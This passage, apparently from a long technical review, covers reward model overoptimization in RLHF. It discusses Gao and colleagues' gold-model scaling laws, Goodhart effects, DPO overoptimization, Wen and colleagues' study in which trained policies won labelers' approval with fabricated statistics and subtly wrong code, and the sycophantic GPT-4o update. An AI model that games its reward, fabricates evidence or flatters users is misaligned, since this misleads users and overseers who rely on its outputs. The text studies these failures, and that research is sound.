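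People found some regressions only by reading the outputs. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhymes, although the model kept improving overall. Meta responded by also training on the best samples from all earlier versions. It could also check for such regressions with little extra work. In each new round of annotation, labelers compared replies from the new model and the previous one, so Meta could use the data for the next reward model to see whether the latest update had helped.

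In a more recent Meta project, the measurements did diverge. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. Before each release, they measured how often reward models scored the new version's replies above the old one's, separately for public users' conversations and internal ones. They then compared the two versions on live users for a week.

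Version 12's win rate jumped to 70.7% on public conversations but fell to 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, whereas it had risen by 18.2% with version 11. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and keep both below 65%, ideally at 60%. They followed this rule for the next three versions, and engagement grew again.

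It makes sense to investigate a suspiciously good score, but the 65% limit is based on a single failed release. Engagement is also a different goal from quality, since people may chat longer with a model for reasons they wouldn't endorse. Version 12 used many more emojis than most versions, and Nie and colleagues later reduced them. But emojis can't be the whole explanation, because the successful version 11 had a similar spike.

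The project's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 61% of the time in that month's live chats with annotators. On the next three batches, from October to December, its accuracy was 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. A later reward model, not trained on the December batch, got 55% of that batch right, and adding the batch to the training data raised the figure to 67%.

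## Experiments with a simulated judge: the curve of true quality against KL

In OpenAI's summarization study and Anthropic's checkpoint ratings, people liked a policy less than its reward predicted, but neither included enough human judgments to fit a formula to the shortfall. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a larger reward model as the judge, because they could compute its score, the gold reward, for as many responses as they liked. As KL grew, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and two short formulas described the curve well.

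### A gold model in place of people

Human labels are too expensive for this kind of measurement because the effects are small. Distinguishing a true win rate of 54% from 50% takes about 600 comparisons, and fitting a curve requires many points for each reward model.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that used human comparisons to train language models to follow written instructions. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the response the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these synthetic comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so each was simpler than the judge it imitated, just as a real reward model is presumably simpler than the people whose judgments it learns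 from.

They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model. They optimized with either PPO, with β set to 0 in nearly every run, or best-of-n sampling by proxy reward. The starting policy averaged 0 on every reward scale, and gold rewards were measured in standard deviations.

The synthetic labels had no noise, since the higher-scoring response always won, even when the two were nearly tied. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and also tried flipping 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Their curves had the same general shape, but with best-of-n, overoptimization was hard to see until they added the noise. Clean labels therefore probably make a proxy look more robust than it would be if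 it were trained on real ones.

### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The fitted laws are

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b log d)

best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b d)

The constants a and b differ by method and reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it stops rising. The laws use d instead of KL because the proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, as it did in Anthropic's 2022 runs.

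Gao and colleagues didn't derive either law from a theory; they tried various formulas and kept the ones that fit. They chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning law has a known defect: its slope is infinite at the very start of a run. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolates much worse.

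Oddly, they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is the curve that every team can plot for free.

### Where quality peaks

The gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b), with a gold reward of a² / (4b)

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

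d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold reward of b × d

Suppose a reinforcement learning run has a = 1 and b = 0.3. The gold reward peaks at 3.1, when d = exp(2.33) = 10.3, or a KL of about 106 nats. Suppose also that the proxy reward rises by 1 for each unit of d.

| KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 225 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
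| 400 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 786 | 28.0 | 0.0 |

The proxy reward keeps rising at the same rate per unit of d after 106 nats, even beyond the point where the policy is no better than the starting model.

The top of the curve is also quite flat. Dividing each law by its own peak removes a and b, so the relative cost of missing the peak is the same for every reward model that follows the law:

| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
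|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 85% | 75% |
| ½ | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |

A reinforcement learning run that stops at half the ideal KL therefore gives up only 5% of the possible improvement, which is a good argument for stopping early. Because quality changes so little near the peak, labelers comparing checkpoints on either side of it will mostly report a tie, and a team that waits for a clear decline in human preference will have trained well past the best checkpoint.

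The location of the peak is very sensitive to a and b, because it depends exponentially on a/b. If b falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the peak moves from 106 nats to 403 and the best gold reward rises from 3.1 to 5.0. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

### What moves the curve

With larger proxies, the gold reward kept rising to a higher KL before it fell. Gao and colleagues held the policy and the data fixed and found that, in the reinforcement learning runs, the constant a could be the same for proxies of every size, while b decreased smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For best-of-n, both constants changed with proxy size. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

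More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. The extra passes didn't improve the gold reward after optimization.

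Test loss may help a team choose between a small reward model and a large one, but it is a poor way to choose among near-identical ones. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence, across proxies of different sizes and amounts of data, that test loss alone predicts how much optimization a reward model can withstand. But Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and the one with the worst test loss was the one that didn't overoptimize under best-of-n.

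A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The experiment compared only two sizes, so this may not hold generally. If it does, a team could locate the peak with a small policy before training a large one against the same reward model.

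### A KL penalty as early stopping

When Gao and colleagues varied β, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A higher β made the policy settle at a lower KL, where its outputs were about as good as those of an unpenalized policy stopped at the same KL. In the example above, a policy that the penalty holds at 50 nats gets a gold reward of 2.9, the same as an unpenalized checkpoint at 50 nats.

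On this evidence, the penalty restrains a run without improving it. It is still useful in practice, because the policy settles by itself and no one has to choose the right moment to stop. The drawback is that the proxy reward is higher for the same gold reward, so the reward curve makes the run look better than it is.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, even when β is 0. This indirect limit on KL seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

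Coste and colleagues' results fit the early-stopping account. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this considerably lowered the final gold reward. When they instead trained five reward models and gave the policy the lowest of the five scores, which is harder to exploit, a β of 0.01 was enough to prevent the decline without noticeably lowering the final gold reward.

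### Why KL cannot compare optimization methods

Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed method, plotting gold reward against KL gave clean curves with consistent peaks. KL was misleading for comparisons between methods, because PPO needed far more of it than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it.

Best-of-n only selects among responses the starting policy already writes, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Keeping the best of four responses gives a KL of at most 0.64 nats, yet the kept response can score higher than a fresh sample from the starting policy up to 80% of the time on the reward used to select it. PPO builds each update on the last, and without a KL penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, partly through changes unrelated to the reward. A PPO policy at 10 nats may therefore be barely optimized, while best-of-n requires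 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues computed the KL for best-of-n with the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound. Suppose the starting policy has just two possible answers and gives each half the time. Even a policy that always gives the better one has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The error is small when every response is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat. The correction therefore matters for one-word answers but much less for paragraphs, and it can't explain the difference between PPO and best-of-n on open-ended prompts.

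Even two PPO studies may not share a scale. Coste and colleagues estimated KL with k2, which doesn't average to the true value.

Proxy reward was a better common axis than KL for comparing PPO with best-of-n. The two methods' gold rewards looked much more alike when plotted against it, though PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and eventually reached a higher gold reward. This comparison works only if both methods optimize the same proxy.

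### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Gao and colleagues connect the constants a and b to Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the two most relevant categories. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held.

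The regressional effect can be calculated in a simple case. Let the proxy reward equal the gold reward plus independent noise, with both following bell curves centered on 0. Then, for responses with a given proxy reward,

expected gold reward = proxy reward × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the gold reward and N that of the noise. If the two variances are equal, responses with a proxy reward of 2 have an expected gold reward of 1, and those with 4 have 2. Half of every gain is an illusion, but the other half is real, so the gold reward never turns down. Gao and colleagues accordingly read the difference between the proxy's slope and a as the regressional part.

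The downturn must have another cause. Heavy-tailed error could produce a downturn, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that such error can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores. Gao and colleagues think the main cause in their runs is extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the text the proxy was trained on. They interpret b as a measure of this effect. On this interpretation, b falls as proxies get larger because larger proxies extrapolate better.

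*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the mechanism with a toy problem that has three possible answers. Answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The preference data compare A with B a thousand times but A with C only once. By the Bradley–Terry formula, C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, nothing else in the data contradicts the result, so the best-fitting score for C is infinitely far above A's.

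To see what this does to a policy, suppose training stops early enough that the reward model gives A a score of 1, B 0 and C 5. Suppose also that the reference model almost never writes C, choosing it once in a thousand times and splitting the rest evenly between A and B. The ideal policy for each β is then:

| β | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
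| 2 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 4.34 | 0.14 | 5.4 |

Mild optimization mostly shifts probability from B to A, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. Stronger optimization shifts probability to C, and the true reward collapses. One unlucky label in about a thousand is enough to make the true reward rise and then fall. With ten answers like C, each compared only once, the chance that at least one wins its comparison is 96%.

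The classification has two other categories. In causal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, such as length when informative answers happen to be long. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their curves. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Their models were too weak to do this, and they caution that the laws may break down for models that can.

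### An estimate for repeated retraining

The reinforcement learning law also gives a rough value for replacing the reward model during training. Suppose a team divides a run that covers a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

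gold reward = d (a − b log d + b log k)

The benefit of retraining is therefore b × d × log k. In the running example, using two rounds instead of one adds 2.1 to the peak gold reward of 3.1. A third round adds another 1.3 and a fourth adds 0.9. Retraining reduces only the extremal part of the problem, since the coefficient a doesn't appear in the added term.

The estimate can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, and it looks optimistic even for a few. Adding up the distances assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested that way of training in simulation and found that it worked badly, because a policy that had overoptimized once was hard to repair and its outputs became less varied. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice.

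The same simulations support retraining the reward model. After one round, with a reward model trained on comparisons for 1,000 instructions, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive in that range. This also held when the researchers kept the amount of training data constant, so the improvement wasn't only due to later reward models having more data. But pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

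### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the largest KL that the policy may reach, then the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√( min{ K, log M } )

Extra KL therefore stops helping once K passes log M.

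The proof has a KL half and a data half, and both assume that gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The KL half is the limit of σ√(2K) from the discussion of heavy tails. The data half starts with the number of responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only some fraction p of those are relevant to any given prompt, which leaves about 2pM. For all other responses, the best available guess is the average reward.

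No policy can then do better than to pick the best of those N = 2pM responses every time. To limit how good the best one can be, take any positive number s. The exponential of s times the largest reward is at most the sum of the exponentials for all N rewards, and that sum averages N exp(s²σ²/2), with rewards measured from their mean. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

expected best reward ≤ (log N)/s + sσ²/2

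This is the expression from the KL half with log N in place of K, so choosing the best s gives σ√(2 log N). Together, and with a small correction for prompts that have no relevant response in the data, the two halves yield

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. If a team spends its M comparisons on every pair among about √(2M) responses, it learns their complete ranking and can pick the best relevant one. Since log √M is half of log M, the guaranteed gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when the budgets are large.

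Adding data raises the limit slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand relevant to a prompt, the limit is 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 4.2σ.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, selected responses to 128 new prompts by best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the peak gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the formulas fit as follows, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit:

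| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it hardly separates √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better (R² of 0.954 against 0.951). The larger proxies favored √(log M), whose R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all the settings. The √(log M) law also fit even though the gold rewards were somewhat lopsided on the four prompts whose distributions the researchers examined, so the rewards may not need to follow a bell curve.

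None of these experiments trained a policy. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested policy tilting, which reweights a pool of responses from the reference model by the exponential of their proxy reward. This reweighting approximates the ideal policy for a given β without reinforcement learning. They left policy training and human preferences to future work.

They advise setting the KL budget K close to log(pM), since a smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. Someone running PPO shouldn't use that number directly. With 1,000 comparisons it is at most 7 nats, but the simulated PPO policy in the first round of the retraining experiment kept a positive gold reward until about 200 nats. The formula assumes that all of the KL goes toward raising reward, while much of PPO's KL comes from other changes to the policy.

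The slow growth of the KL limit with dataset size probably does carry over, so a tenfold larger dataset does not justify a tenfold larger limit. A team that has found its own peak with human comparisons would do better to start from the KL at that peak and raise the limit cautiously.

### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. Instead of a gold reward, they used a win rate, which was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew.

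Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fit about as well, so the general shape of the curve seems more dependable than the exact formula.

When β was low enough to allow a large KL, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL continued to rise. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or none.

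DPO defines an implicit reward, β times the log ratio between the policy and the reference model, and a team can check how often this reward ranks the preferred response higher. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy and the training loss had little or no relation to the win rate. A team monitoring DPO therefore has KL and any outside judgments it collects, but no useful counterpart to the reward curve.

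Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the data, much as in the three-answer example. Suppose the data contain one comparison that A won against B, one that B won against A, and none that include C. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy also writes them equally often. The policy could do this by writing only A and B, half the time each, or by almost always writing C and splitting the rest evenly between A and B.

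### What a gold model leaves out

These curves all measure how far a proxy departs from its judge, but not how far the judge departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

The paper's own samples include a case where the gold model scored a wrong answer above a correct one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, and the gold reward fell to −0.34, which the experiment counts as overoptimization. But with n = 30,000 it selected an answer about a pothole, which is wrong but had a gold reward of 0.55, so the gold curve treats it as the best of the three. The gold model is also a reward model of the same general design as the proxies, so they may learn its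 mistakes more easily than a person's.

Researchers can make a simulated judge behave more like a group of people by making its labels less consistent. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). But training on its labels gave different overoptimization results from training on human feedback, because GPT-4 was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues replaced it with 13 simulated annotators, built from various models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. The new simulation reproduced the overoptimization seen with human feedback.

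Random flips imitate carelessness and disagreement, which tend to average out over many labels, but not mistakes that most people share, like the preference for copied sentences among OpenAI's labelers in 2019. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model fitted to those people's judgments would have given this behavior a high score, and the gold reward would have kept rising.

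## A 2024 experiment in which human approval rose without correctness

Gao and colleagues used a simulated judge in place of people, so their curves are useful only if people can recognize a good output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers. After RLHF, people approved the policies' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct, and people made more mistakes in judging them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found faults in the training setup that weaken the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF.

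### Two tasks with known answers

In the question-answering task, the policy answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, whose gold answers reflect the votes of three to five people who read without a time limit. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program for a problem from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, an average of 34.

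Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three reward signals:

| Setup | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | Reward model trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers |
| Questions, task-specific reward | Reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from this task |
| Programming | 1 if the program passes the two easiest tests, otherwise 0 |

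There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward imitates labelers more crudely. In a pilot study, labelers mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The two-test reward correlated with labelers' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between labelers. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

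The team kept 35 of 45 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. It also kept 10 of 20 programmers, mainly engineering and computer science students, after dropping those who cheated or were careless in a trial round. Labelers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, or ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. For 250 questions per dataset, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had written them, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The study took 150 hours in all.

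### Approval, correctness and labelers' errors

Approval is the share of outputs that labelers think are probably correct, and correctness is the share that are correct. The labelers' error rate is the share of their verdicts that are wrong, whether they approve an incorrect output or reject a correct one. Their false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that they approve.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
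|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setup. With the general reward, Chandna and colleagues reported that it was about 52% before training and 50% after, the same as guessing between two answers.

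Wen and colleagues' abstract gives the rise in false positives as 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, labelers approved wrong answers 59% more often after the model was trained with the task-specific reward, and wrong programs 62% more often. The comparison covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase.

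An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin flip. (That is slightly unfair to the labelers, because "unsure" counted as disapproval and was therefore an error whenever the answer was correct.)

Laziness is also an unlikely explanation. Between 71% and 90% of labelers, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained policy's outputs. Labelers judging answers used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

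Approval can rise while correctness stays flat. In a made-up example, labelers judge 100 answers before training and 100 after, and 50 are correct each time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 30 | 30 |
| Correct, rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong, approved | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 18 |
| Approval | 50% | 62% |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate | 40% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% |

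The whole gain in approval comes from labelers accepting 12 more wrong answers. A team without gold answers would see only the approval figures, which look like progress.

### How wrong outputs won approval

One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals. Both models chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The starting model argued, confusingly, that publishers could spend the subscription income they would no longer collect. The trained policy offered quotations full of figures, including a study's estimate that the UK economy would benefit by $1.7 billion a year. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were real, it wouldn't support the answer, because a gain to the national economy isn't income for publishers. The labeler agreed with the answer anyway, writing that the "statement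 and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

In one programming problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, each holding a single 25-, 50- or 100-ruble note. The program must determine whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The starting model's program looked up the notes of the two previous customers even when there weren't two, and a labeler easily spotted the mistake. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but less obviously. It passed all five tests the labeler wrote, and the labeler accepted it.

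A program that passed a labeler's tests could even be less correct than one that failed them. On another problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the labeler's first test. The trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the labeler wrote. Its nested loops were hard to follow, so the labeler had to rely on those tests. This is roughly what training encouraged, since it rewarded programs for passing two simple tests and labelers tend to write simple tests.

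In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, labelers favored copied summaries, but the text they chose was at least mostly true. Labelers in the 2024 experiment were specifically trying to judge whether the model's output was true.

### When labelers share the reward model's blind spot

Human evaluation is a useful check on reward as long as people and the reward model make different mistakes. If both are impressed by confident arguments with plenty of quotations, a policy that learns to write them will gain in reward and in win rate together. The measured win rate may even match the one predicted from the reward gap, which would normally be reassuring. KL can't settle the matter, since it doesn't measure quality. (Wen and colleagues' labelers judged outputs singly instead of in pairs, so the effect on win rates is an inference, but I see no reason for pairs to be immune.)

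Approval can also favor the wrong policy. Wen and colleagues trained other policies on correctness, rewarding an answer only if it matched the gold answer and a program only if it passed every test. These policies became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not improve the policies' arguments, and labelers often said they were unsure. A team that chose policies by their gain in approval would have picked those that had become more persuasive over those that had become more accurate.

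The team also tried to detect wrong programs without relying on people, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a more flexible probe and tuned its settings, but it did little better than guessing on their policy's programs. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behavior, which leaves a clear trace, while the RLHF policy may simply have been wrong.

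### What the models could see during training

Chandna and colleagues read the released code and reran part of the question-answering experiment. They found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so the models could not check the argument against it.

The policy received only the beginning of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. In their reproduction, the policy came to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It could rarely learn to answer correctly, so the main way left to raise the reward was to make its arguments sound better.

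They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. The reward rose again, and this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

This challenge is serious but partial. Chandna and colleagues reran only the setup with the general reward and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how labelers would have judged the repaired policy. They also found that the experiment's code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result. They accept the general danger, and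 note that optimizing for user approval has misled people in deployed products.

In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because a person with little time can't check a long text either. They call the work a "model organism", meaning a flawed system built for study, and point out that they never prompted or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. (An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without a passage. But it leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs as well, so few readers would have noticed.)

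The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the lesson for monitoring much less. Monitoring should catch faults like a missing passage, and here reward and human approval both rose while the policy was mostly guessing. Checking answers against a gold key reveals the problem, as does counting how often the policy picks each answer letter.

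### Ratings before and after the outcome

A policy can also mislead people when it has all the facts. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant could see every product's features, but customers had to ask about them. The team trained one assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given once the customer had learned whether the product met their needs. A larger language model played the customers during training.

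Then 200 people tried the assistants. Right after the conversation, they rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they knew the outcome, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second. An immediate human evaluation would have missed nearly all of this difference. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result, in which the share of responses with top ratings rose to more than 80% after RLHF while misleading language became more common.

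Waiting for the outcome is therefore one remedy with a large measured effect, at least when the outcome arrives soon or a model can plausibly simulate it.

### How much help improves people's judgments

Other studies have measured the effects of giving people assistance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and the topic in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) was little-known technologies. In the last two studies, participants either followed a debate between two AI systems or heard from a single AI adviser that was wrong half the time.

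| Help | Task | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Fact-checking, hard cases | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Majority vote | Fact-checking | 75.1% | 80.6% |
| Practice | Fact-checking | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Debate | COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | COVID-19 claims | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate | Little-known technologies | 41.3% | 57.6% |
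| Single adviser | Little-known technologies | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser most closely matches ordinary human evaluation, in which the evaluator sees a policy's argument for its own answer and no opposing argument. Rahman and colleagues found that when a mistaken adviser contradicted participants who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of them still had it at the end.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, showing labelers the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. But once the labelers had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the verdict with its reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. The most accurate method used the AI's verdict when the AI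 was confident and a majority vote of people with evidence when it wasn't. It reached 91.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone.

The evidence for debate is mixed. A one-round debate didn't help Jain and colleagues' labelers. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, far longer than the three minutes Wen and colleagues allowed per question. Carro and colleagues' participants were wrong more than 40% of the time even after a debate, though combining their votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges mostly gained little or nothing from debate.

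None of these three studies trained a policy to win the approval of human judges, which is what RLHF does. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did train a policy against its judge, but the judge was a weaker AI model. The policy solved math problems, and without debate its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic needed a strict word limit because in early runs it learned to win by writing at length.

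*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps AI judges mostly by reducing false positives, the error that became more common among Wen and colleagues' labelers. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The effects of more time and of real expertise are still unknown because Wen and colleagues varied neither. The closest available measurement is the gain from practice in fact-checking. More time presumably helps, since their untimed readers supplied the gold answers, but nobody has measured how many minutes it would take to return the false positive rate to its level before training.

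## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: test results and expert impressions disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a live trial had liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. Feedback from ChatGPT's users mostly showed whether a reply pleased them, whereas Wen and colleagues' labelers had at least tried to judge whether answers were correct.

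OpenAI didn't publish the reward or KL curves for this update, so the case is evidence about human evaluation and release decisions, not about whether those curves would have given a warning.

### How the reward changed

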